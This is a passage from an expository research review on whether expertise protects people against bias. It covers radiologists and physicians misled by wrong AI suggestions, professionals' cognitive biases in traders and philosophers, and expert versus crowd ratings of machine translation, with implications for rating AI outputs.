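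The table also roughly shows how well each group told good suggestions from bad ones. The inexperienced radiologists agreed with 79.7 per cent of the right suggestions. They misread 80.2 per cent of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, and if most of those mistakes came from copying the suggestion, they followed bad advice nearly as often as good advice. The very experienced radiologists agreed with 82.3 per cent of the right suggestions and followed at most 54.5 per cent of the wrong ones.

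Someone who copied all 40 suggestions without looking at the mammograms would have got 28 right, or 70 per cent. If the percentages in the table hold for those 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62 per cent right overall, and the very experienced ones, with over 15 years of practice, got about 71 per cent, roughly one percentage point more than copying.

Calling all of this bias would be unfair. A junior radiologist who has just watched a system get ten out of ten right has good reason to trust it over her own uncertain impression. Strictly, automation bias requires that the radiologist could have seen the error, and someone with little training often couldn't.

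### What a simulated system and frequent errors do to the estimate

Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not test how well the radiologists read mammograms without AI. Each row of the table therefore combines any gain from right suggestions with any loss from wrong ones. Suppose that the very experienced radiologists would have got 70 per cent right unaided and the inexperienced ones 50 per cent. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points for the experts and 30 for the novices. The experts would still be far more accurate, but mostly because of their knowledge rather than because they were better at resisting wrong suggestions. These unaided figures are invented, but the results don't rule them out.

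The AI suggestions were simulated, and real systems probably make most of their mistakes on images that people also find hard. If the researchers attached wrong suggestions to images that experts find clear, the experts would have caught them more easily than a real system's errors, and the study would overstate the value of experience. But no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have taken less care than they would at work, which would exaggerate the bias.

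The system was also wrong on 30 per cent of the test mammograms, which Sánchez says is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. This exaggerates the overall loss of accuracy. If the error rate were 2 per cent and the radiologists responded to correct and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment, the inexperienced group would be right 78.5 per cent of the time and the very experienced group 81.6 per cent. The gap between them would shrink from about ten percentage points to three.

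The AI's high error rate in the experiment, though, could lead to an underestimate of how much each wrong suggestion sways radiologists. A radiologist who sees an error every three or four mammograms has good reason to grow suspicious, while one whose system is wrong once in fifty may stop checking. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

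Studies with an unaided baseline confirm that wrong AI suggestions make clinicians less accurate. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cite a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below its unaided level. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, adds that eye-tracking showed readers looking at these cancers less often and for less time. They seem to have searched less carefully, rather than noticed the tumours and deferred to the AI.

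Only one of these experiments with a baseline also separates readers by experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel).

| Readers | Rated these scans unremarkable without AI | Rated them unremarkable with the false mark |
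|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, all three groups did about equally well on these scans, so better knowledge can't easily explain why the very experienced readers resisted the wrong suggestions. This is the best evidence here that experience protects against the influence of a suggestion itself, but each row comes from only three people looking at ten scans.

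### Residents with and without breast-imaging training

Experience looked even more protective in a simulation from October 2026. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

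The residents read 15 fictional cases, which ChatGPT had written and two radiologists had checked and edited. Each case included a written report of a scan, without images, along with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. The researchers made two versions of every case that differed only in the risk estimate, which was suitable in one and wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points in the other. Each resident saw one randomly assigned version of each case and chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or annual screening.

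| Residents and task | Correct with the right estimate | Correct with the wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, BI-RADS category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage, next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced, BI-RADS category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced, next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents' errors would have been dangerous in a real clinic. In cancer cases, they chose the right next step 23 times out of 25 when the risk estimate was right and 12 times when it was wrong. The advanced residents did so 22 times out of 25 when the estimate was right and 24 times when it was wrong, a difference well within chance.

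Dusunceli Atman and colleagues calculate that an advanced resident's odds of following a wrong estimate were 0.09 times those of an early-stage resident. If early-stage residents followed half of the wrong estimates, advanced residents would have followed about 8 per cent. The study had few participants, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 0.03 to 0.30, or about 3 to 23 per cent in the same example.

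Residents in their fourth or fifth year resisted wrong suggestions almost completely, while radiologists with over 15 years of practice misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with them. Seniority can't explain this gap. The tasks were different, and the residents' written cases were probably much easier for anyone who had learned the material. The hard part of reading a mammogram is seeing what is there, and the reports already described that. Each report was also written to fit a particular category, so a resident who knew the BI-RADS vocabulary could often work out the answer from the text.

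The early-stage residents mostly lacked that knowledge. Even when the screen showed the right estimate, they chose the correct category in only 44 per cent of the cancer cases, so the study can't separate the effects of their ignorance from those of their trust in the AI. It also can't separate the effect of years of training from that of the breast-imaging rotation, since the advanced residents had more of both. The residents filled in the forms online without supervision, and some may have looked things up.

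One result does isolate automation bias in the strict sense. Among the responses that gave the correct category despite a wrong estimate, 19.4 per cent still followed the AI when choosing the next step, even though the residents had interpreted the evidence correctly. Raters who mark an AI answer for factual errors before giving it an overall score could fail in a similar way, by spotting an error and still scoring the answer highly.

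The advanced residents were also better at judging when to trust the AI. On a scale of 1 to 5, their median confidence in its estimates was 5 when the estimates were right and 1 when they were wrong. For the early-stage residents, the medians were 4 and 3.

### Wrong advice in fluent prose

A chatbot's answer can persuade a doctor more than a BI-RADS category or percentage alone, because it includes reasons, which can sound good even when the conclusion is wrong.

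*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six patients.

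Three other physicians scored the quality of the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. First-choice diagnoses were correct 90.5 per cent of the time with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent of the time with flawed advice.

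These averages include the three patients for whom both groups received good advice. If the flawed advice did no harm on those patients, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. The effect on people who read the bad advice was probably larger, because only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical publication.

A course in critical evaluation evidently did not make these physicians immune. But as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also didn't compare senior and junior physicians.

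Jiyoung Song and colleagues measured expertise and used real mistakes made by language models. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers evaluated 100 chest-imaging cases with help from a model. In one set-up, GPT-5 worked from a radiologist's written description of the images and was right 76 per cent of the time. In the other, the older GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right 27 per cent of the time.

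Readers with more expertise had 46 per cent lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. If less expert readers accepted half of the wrong suggestions, more expert ones would accept about 35 per cent. This protection is much weaker than in the simulation with fictional cases, where the same starting point gave 8 per cent.

When the model's reasoning was of higher quality, readers were less likely to reject a right suggestion, but their odds of accepting a wrong one were 71 per cent higher. In one case, the model mistook a tumour of the lining of the lung for a different cancer and explained the scan persuasively, and four out of five readers accepted its diagnosis. These are associations, so features of the cases might explain some of the pattern. Still, they suggest that doctors can be swayed in the same way as the crowd raters who overlooked factual errors in confident prose.

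Such deference may depend little on whether the advice comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, but some believed it came from an AI system and others believed it came from a human expert. The advice impaired both groups' diagnoses to a similar extent. If this holds for rating work, showing raters a senior colleague's verdict could do as much harm as showing them an AI's.

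### Doctors who reject good advice

Resistance to AI suggestions is useful only if it is selective, because a doctor who ignores every suggestion also misses the right ones. Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians, describes research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. About 75 per cent of studies on the topic find this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

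Sánchez reviews a trial of 50 physicians that fits this account. Physicians who could use GPT-4 as well as ordinary reference sources scored a median of 76 per cent on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74 per cent for those with only the ordinary sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians with access to it evidently failed to use much of the information it could have provided, but the researchers didn't measure why. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions.

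The experiments that compared levels of experience show little sign of this problem. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study agreed with correct suggestions slightly more often than less experienced radiologists did, and the advanced residents in the 2026 simulation trusted correct estimates more than the early-stage residents did. In both cases, the more experienced group was better at telling right from wrong, rather than simply less willing to accept suggestions.

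Experts also have less to gain from AI suggestions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses significantly improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Most of that improvement disappeared when the model's answers were biased, so less experienced physicians also have the most to lose from a bad system.

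Two other studies from 2026 included doctors of different seniority, but neither shows how much experience protects them. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* covers 42 orthopaedic doctors of intermediate or senior rank. The benefit from AI did not differ significantly between the two ranks, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Bridging the experience gap*, recruited 16 senior and 32 junior anaesthesiologists but randomly assigned only the juniors to work with or without AI. The seniors served as a benchmark, so the trial can't measure how AI advice affects senior doctors.

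### From experiments to clinics

In real clinics, doctors can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and they know that a mistake could hurt someone. These conditions seem to reduce automation bias without eliminating it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which software had wrongly detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent this led to unnecessary drugs. This is well below the rates in Dratsch's experiment, although a heart tracing may also be easier to check than a mammogram.

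*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against automation bias. In the trial, 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals each saw one of 111 specialists. About two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which wrote a report for the specialist with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The researchers checked whether an automatic classifier could tell from specialists' notes whether they had received such a report. It did little better than chance, which Tao and colleagues take as compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions.

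The evidence is weaker than that suggests. The specialists' notes agreed with the chatbot's diagnosis in about two-thirds of cases and openly disagreed in only a few per cent. In the rest, the specialist had written nothing to compare. If the chatbot usually suggested what a specialist would have written anyway, copying it would not have changed the notes. Automation bias is visible when the chatbot is wrong, and the classifier test did not examine those cases separately. The specialists also spent only about 15 seconds on each report, so they may not have taken in enough of it to be misled.

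AI assistance can also do a lot of good. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. A system that is nearly always right can improve overall results even if doctors accept most of its mistakes. But the job of people who rate AI outputs is to catch those mistakes, so good average results matter little in their case.

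Long use of AI might also weaken the expertise that protects senior doctors. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, that rate was 22.4 per cent in examinations they did without AI. The patients or the season may have differed between the two periods, so this evidence is only preliminary. If AI did cause the decline, a developer can't assume that a doctor who was a reliable overseer when hired will still be one after months of working with the system.

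### How much seniority helps a panel

Experience usually reduces the effect of wrong suggestions. In the very small studies of fictional cases and aneurysms, wrong suggestions had little effect on the most experienced group. In the larger test on mammograms, they still made very experienced radiologists wrong more often than right.

Developers who combine several experts' ratings can therefore get a less accurate result than a single expert would give, if all the experts have seen the same wrong suggestion. Suppose five very experienced radiologists rate a mammogram, the panel adopts a category only if at least three of them choose it, and their errors are independent once they have seen the suggestion. After a right suggestion, each radiologist is correct 82.3 per cent of the time and the panel about 96 per cent. After a wrong one, those figures fall to 45.5 per cent and about 42 per cent.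 A panel of five inexperienced radiologists shown the wrong suggestion would be correct about 6 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, adding more radiologists of either kind after a wrong suggestion would make the panel worse, because each of them is more likely to be wrong than right.

Having each doctor commit to an answer before seeing the AI's is a cheaper remedy than hiring more senior doctors. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that several researchers recommend this, and Yang and colleagues built it into their trial. It stops the AI's suggestion from shaping doctors' first judgment and leaves a record of any change of mind, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. For example, a doctor about to rate two chatbot answers on methotrexate could write down the correct dosing schedule before reading either.

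## Other professions, and the conditions under which experience helps

Researchers have also given bias tests to traders, finance professionals, estate agents, intelligence agents and philosophers, usually alongside students or other people outside the profession. The professionals were sometimes less biased than the comparison group, more often about equally biased, and in two studies more biased.

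### Dealers, investors and the endowment effect

Experience most clearly reduces the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. Suppose a researcher randomly gives each person either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offers to swap it for the other. About half the people should have the item they like less, so about half should swap, but usually far fewer do.

The economist John List tested people who trade sports cards. In 2003 he reported that the endowment effect was negligible among card dealers and very experienced collectors. In *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory* (2004), a study of more than 375 people in a working marketplace, inexperienced consumers showed the effect and very experienced ones largely did not. The very experienced consumers also resisted it in situations that were new to them. Developers would want expert raters' resistance to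 bias to carry over in the same way, because raters constantly see new outputs.

However, experience did not eliminate all of the dealers' errors. In another of List's studies, professional dealers still showed a "more is less" effect, valuing a set of good cards less when it also included a few poor ones.

A much larger study found that experience weakens the endowment effect without removing it. Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2017), in *Endowment Effects in the Field*, followed 1.5 million Indian investors who had applied for shares in companies about to list on the stock exchange. When too many people applied, a lottery decided who got shares. The losers got their money back and could buy the shares once trading began, so winners and losers should soon have held them at similar rates. Instead, 62.4 per cent of winners and 1 per cent of losers held them at the end of the month after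 listing. The gap was smaller among investors with over 30 earlier offerings behind them. On average, winners in this group kept 27 per cent of their allotment for the first month, while losers held the equivalent of 7 per cent.

The gap remained large among people who made more than 30 trades a month, so laziness doesn't explain all of it. But experience wasn't randomly assigned. Investors who were reluctant to sell shares may have stopped applying, which would make experience look more useful than it is.

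### Anchors in finance and property

Professionals also did better in an anchoring study. In *How Much Does Expertise Reduce Behavioral Biases?*, Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen (2008) varied the background information shown to 300 Scandinavian finance professionals and 213 students, then asked them to estimate long-term stock returns. The anchor had a very large effect on the students and a much smaller one on the professionals. The effect on the professionals was still economically important, even among the more experienced ones, and they were not aware that past returns had influenced them.

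Knowledge may explain much of the professionals' advantage. Someone who already has a figure in mind for stock returns has less reason to rely on a number a researcher supplies. Past returns may also help predict future ones, so part of the shift in both groups may have been reasonable.

Estate agents had no such clear advantage when they valued houses. In a 1987 experiment, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and appraise it, after giving them different listing prices for the same property. Both groups' appraisals followed the listing price. Researchers often summarise such results with an anchoring index:

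$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{difference between the average estimates}}{\text{difference between the anchors}}$$

The anchoring index runs from zero for people who ignore the anchor to 100 per cent for people who copy it. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) gives the index as 41 per cent for the agents and 48 per cent for the students. Raising the listing price by $10,000 would therefore have raised the agents' appraisals by about $4,100 and the students' by about $4,800. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, while the agents denied it.

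A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67 per cent for estate agents. *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited* (Black, 1997) found that negotiators who knew the property market often gave little weight to complicated pricing information and based their expectations on the seller's asking price. Relying on the asking price can be reasonable in ordinary business, since a seller may know things about the house that a buyer doesn't, but not in an experiment where the researcher picked the price.

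### Traders who reacted more strongly than students

Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, expected professional traders to resist another bias, myopic loss aversion, but found the opposite. Loss aversion means losses weigh more heavily on people than gains of the same size. It becomes myopic when people check their results so often that they see many small losses and therefore turn down gambles that would pay off over time.

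The researchers recruited 64 students and 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, including some clerks and exchange staff. In each of nine rounds, participants received 100 units of money and chose how much to bet. They had a one-in-three chance of gaining two and a half times their bet and a two-in-three chance of losing it. Some chose a new bet every round and saw each result. Others fixed their bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

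Suppose a person feels losses $\delta$ times as strongly as gains. A single bet of one unit is attractive if

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2.5) - \tfrac{2}{3}\delta > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } \delta < 1.25$$

Over three rounds, the person ends up behind only by losing all three, which happens 8 times in 27. The block of three is attractive if

$$\tfrac{1}{27}(7.5) + \tfrac{6}{27}(4) + \tfrac{12}{27}(0.5) - \tfrac{8}{27}(3\delta) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } \delta < 1.56$$

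A person with a $\delta$ of 1.4 would therefore refuse each bet on its own but accept the same bets in a block of three.

| | Average bet, results after every round | Average bet, results after every three rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 50.9 | 62.5 | 11.6 |
| Traders | 45 | 75 | 30 |

Changing how often people saw results moved the traders' bets about two and a half times as far as the students'. This sensitivity was the traders' weakness, but they didn't always choose worse. The bet returned an average profit of a sixth of a unit for every unit staked, and traders who saw results less often took more advantage of it than the students did.

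When participants later bet their own winnings, the pattern was similar, but the difference between traders and students was only marginally significant. *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (Larson, List and Metcalfe, 2016) describes a later experiment with professional traders in their natural setting. An account of the project, *Myopic Loss Aversion*, reports that the bias exists there too. This supports the finding that traders have the bias, but not that they have more of it than students.

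### Philosophers and intelligence agents

Philosophers are a useful test case because they reason for a living and many know the standard bias problems. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. The government can choose a safe programme that saves 200 of them for certain, or a risky one that has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the risky programme when they read about people saved, and 79 per cent when they read about deaths. For the other academics,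 the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. The framing effect was 47 percentage points among philosophers and 40 among the other academics, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Making half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to consider other ways of describing the case, didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on framing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the short puzzles that the Florida judges took. Being good at catching a wrong first answer evidently didn't protect philosophers here.

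The order of the questions also affected participants' judgments. They rated how bad it was to divert a runaway boxcar so that it killed one person instead of five, on a scale where 7 is extremely bad. The average rating was 3.2 when this case came first and 4.2 when it followed a case of pushing or dropping someone in front of the boxcar. Philosophers were no less affected than other participants, which matches what the same researchers found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012).

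David Mandel, a psychologist, has suggested that choices in the disease problem may be rational. If people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", the safe programme is better in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have the same effect whenever it appears, but in their data, preferences moved closer to an even split when a problem came second.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found a result more favourable to philosophers. They gave moral philosophers and lay people five scenarios, each designed to trigger a different bias. In one, a man can save five swimmers by making a noise that diverts a shark, which will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that he should make noises "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while others rated a version that mentioned the fisherman's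 death instead. Across all five scenarios, both groups were biased, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. On the shark case and the disease problem, however, the philosophers were less biased than the lay people. Wiegmann later said that only the advantage on the disease problem would remain significant after a correction for testing several biases at once.

The two studies disagree about the disease problem. One possible reason is that they used different comparison groups. Most of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's non-philosophers had doctorates, so if long education of any kind reduces framing effects, philosophers would show smaller effects than the general public but not smaller than other academics.

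Other researchers had earlier reported that both philosophers and lay people judged a moral case differently when they imagined themselves in it than when they imagined someone else. Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect in either group and think the effect probably doesn't exist.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study in which Valerie Reyna and colleagues found larger framing effects among intelligence agents than among students or other adults. Reyna's explanation is that experience teaches people to rely on the gist of a situation rather than its exact numbers. "Some people will certainly be saved" and "some people will certainly die" have very different gists, even when the numbers match. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a broader meta-analysis of framing studies that found no significant difference between types of participant, so the agents may be an exception.

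### Regular environments and clear feedback

The best-known explanation of when experience helps comes from Kahneman, who had spent decades documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied people with impressive intuitions, such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person sees reliably predict outcomes, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander who has seen many buildings burn can meet both conditions, while someone who forecasts politics ten years ahead meets neither. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition when neither condition holds.

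James Shanteau had reached a similar view in *Competence in Experts* (1992) by sorting professions according to how well their members perform. Livestock judges, weather forecasters and accountants did well. Court judges, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers did badly, while doctors and nurses had mixed records. He attributed the difference to the tasks. Experts do better when they judge things rather than human behaviour, when problems repeat and can be broken into parts, and when feedback and objective analysis are available.

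The table compares this account with the studies above. The middle column is an estimate because none of the researchers measured how much feedback their participants got at work.

| Professionals and bias | Feedback at work on this kind of judgment | Bias compared with less experienced people |
|---|---|---|
| Card dealers, endowment effect | Fast and clear | Much smaller |
| Finance professionals, anchoring | Slow and noisy | Much smaller |
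| Estate agents, anchoring | Slow, and influenced by the anchor | Slightly smaller |
| Futures traders, myopic loss aversion | Very fast but noisy | Larger |
| Intelligence agents, framing | Slow or absent | Larger |
| Philosophers, framing and order | Absent | Similar in most tests |

The dealers and philosophers fit this explanation well. A dealer who asks too much for a card soon sees customers walk away, but philosophers never get such feedback on their judgments about the runaway boxcar. The estate agents fit too, if asking prices influence what buyers pay. An agent who copies the asking price will then often see the house sell for close to that amount and conclude that the estimate was sound.

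The finance professionals' results are harder to explain. They resisted the anchor much better than students did, even though long-term stock returns are about as irregular as anything people forecast and the feedback takes decades. General investing skill is not an obvious reason. Mendoza College of Business' *Do Financial Experts Make Better Decisions Than the Rest of Us?* describes a study of 84 Swedish fund managers who invested their own money no better than similar people outside the profession and showed familiar biases. Knowing roughly what shares have returned in the past would be enough to weaken an anchor, and people can learn that from a book.

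The account also does not explain why experience would make a bias worse. It implies that professionals who get poor feedback should be no better than novices, but the futures traders and intelligence agents were more biased than students. And it does not predict that card dealers' resistance would carry over to unfamiliar situations, since intuition built from repeated cues should work only for those cues.

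These gaps are less surprising given that Kahneman and Klein set out to explain when professionals' intuitions are accurate, not when professionals resist irrelevant cues. Perhaps people learn the habits their job rewards, which may or may not protect them in a bias test. Dealers make a living by parting with things they own. Floor traders have to react quickly to losses, which may be useful at work but looks like a bias in Haigh and List's experiment. This explanation fits both groups, but it came after the results and needs to be tested separately.

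### Feedback for people who rate AI outputs

A programmer who rates AI-written code can run it and see within seconds whether it works. Over years of doing this, programmers learn which kinds of code tend to fail, so both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions largely hold. They hold less well for code that works but contains a security flaw, because the programmer may not learn of the flaw for months, if ever.

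A consultant who rates a chatbot's advice on business strategy has much less chance to learn from experience. If a company follows the advice, the results may take years to appear and will also depend on competitors, the economy and luck. Nobody will find out how the rejected advice would have turned out. Long experience may make the consultant more confident about such ratings without making the ratings more accurate.

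Experience can help an expert judge some parts of an answer more than others. A doctor may be better at judging whether a chatbot's recommended dose is safe than whether its explanation will persuade a patient to take it, because doctors get better feedback on the first question.

Raters can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed unusually good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself, and each new case strengthened his trust in his intuition. A developer who rewards raters for agreeing with the majority risks a milder version of this problem. If most raters favour confident prose, a rater who marks down a confident but incorrect answer will wrongly learn that doing so was a mistake.

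Developers can give raters better feedback by mixing in answers with planted errors and telling raters straight away what they missed. They can also follow Shanteau and divide a vague question about quality into parts that raters can check, such as whether the dose is right and whether the answer mentions the main risks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that neither reflection nor expertise helped philosophers, and they suggest feedback-based training as a more promising way to reduce bias. A fair test for raters of AI outputs would measure whether such training still helps with irrelevant cues they did not practise on.

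## Translations, summaries and chatbot answers rated by both groups

Most of the professionals in the studies covered so far were not rating AI outputs, but researchers working on translation software, automatic summaries and chatbots have asked experts and lay people to rate the same outputs. Nearly all of these studies compare the two groups side by side, and several use expert opinion as the standard, so they give clearer evidence that the groups differ than of why they differ.

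### When machine translation seemed to match human translators

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their software translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd raters scored translated sentences from 0 to 100, and the scores for human and machine translations did not differ significantly, which was enough to meet the researchers' definition of "human parity".

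Careless rating makes this definition easier to meet. When raters pay less attention, their scores are noisier, and a real difference between a machine and a translator is less likely to show up as significant.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with two professional translators and three bilingual lay raters. The lay raters were language-technology researchers, so probably more careful than a typical crowd. All five ranked human, Microsoft and Google translations of the same news sentences.

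Both groups ranked the human translation first on 299 sentences originally written in Chinese. On a scale combining their rankings, professionals placed it 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's translation, and lay raters placed it 0.38 points ahead. Only the professionals' gap was statistically significant, although the lay raters made more judgments (2,088 against 1,785). The professionals also agreed with each other more, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.13 for the lay raters. Both figures are low, and the professionals' figure comes from a single pair of people.

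Microsoft's test sentences, as well as the lay raters, had made the software look good. Half of the sentences were originally written in English. Translators had put them into Chinese, and the software translated them back. On these sentences, Toral and colleagues found no significant difference between the software and the human translation, perhaps because translated text tends to be simpler than original writing.

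The other problem was missing context. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), an overlapping team, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, showed professional translators either single sentences or whole articles and asked which of two translations better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese original.

| What the professionals saw | Preferred the machine | Preferred the human | No preference |
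|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 41.4% | 9.1% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 52.0% | 11.0% |

Only the preference for the human translation of whole articles was statistically significant. In one article, the software translated the name of a Hong Kong event as the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only the second sentence could easily miss the mistake.

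Professionals who saw isolated sentences reached the same verdict on accuracy as Microsoft's crowd raters. They did better on fluency, where they preferred the human translation even when they saw one sentence at a time. Developers who pay for experts may gain little if they show them only isolated sentences.

### Crowd raters and professionals on the same scale

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a Google study, compared ratings from crowd raters and professional translators. Both groups used the same scale, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), to score ten translations of each text from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition for translation systems. For English to German, three of the ten were human translations, including a paraphrase in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could.

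| English-to-German translation | Average score from crowd raters | Average score from professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Highest-rated machine | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Lowest-rated machine | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd raters scored Human A's translation only 0.09 points above the best machine translation, while the professionals scored it 0.95 points above. For Chinese-to-English translation, the crowd gave a machine the highest score and ranked one of the two human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked both human translations at the top. The competition's official ratings differed even more from the professionals' ratings, placing the only human translation they covered last out of nine.

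A separate group of professionals then marked the individual errors in every translation, and the researchers usually counted five points for a major error and one for a minor one. This produced mostly the same ranking as the professionals' scores from 0 to 6. The ranking is unlikely to be noise, since the two groups used different methods. But both groups could share their profession's tastes, which the human translators presumably shared too.

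Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd raters ranked the paraphrase below some machines because they are biased towards literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. The scores don't support this very well. Compared with Human A, the paraphrase lost 0.16 points with the crowd and 0.58 with the professionals, in each case about a third of the distance between the group's highest and lowest scores. The crowd raters were therefore lenient towards the machines rather than unusually harsh on the paraphrase, which looks more like overlooking errors than disliking free translation.

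This fits earlier research that Läubli and colleagues cite, in which crowd raters working in 11 languages gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little. It does not show whether crowd raters overlook errors because they lack training or because they work too fast.

### Training, time and method in English–Russian studies

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating these explanations because it compares three groups instead of two. All three marked errors in Russian translations of English texts from WMT's 2024 competition. The first group was WMT's own raters. The second was an in-house group of native Russian speakers with advanced English, who needed no translation degree or experience. The third was 13 professional translators who had passed an editing test and an interview.

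| Raters | Median time per translated passage | Errors marked per passage | Major errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WMT campaign | 0.57 minutes | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house group | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The professionals marked about seven times as many errors as the campaign's raters, but their training doesn't explain most of the difference. The in-house group marked 2.69 more errors per passage than the campaign's raters, which is two-thirds of the gap, and the professionals marked 1.32 more than the in-house group.

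The in-house group and the campaign used nearly the same method, although the in-house guidelines had extra examples of errors. Formal training in translation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The in-house raters may have found more errors because they spent four times as long on each passage. They may also have been more careful or more fluent to begin with, and careful people work more slowly.

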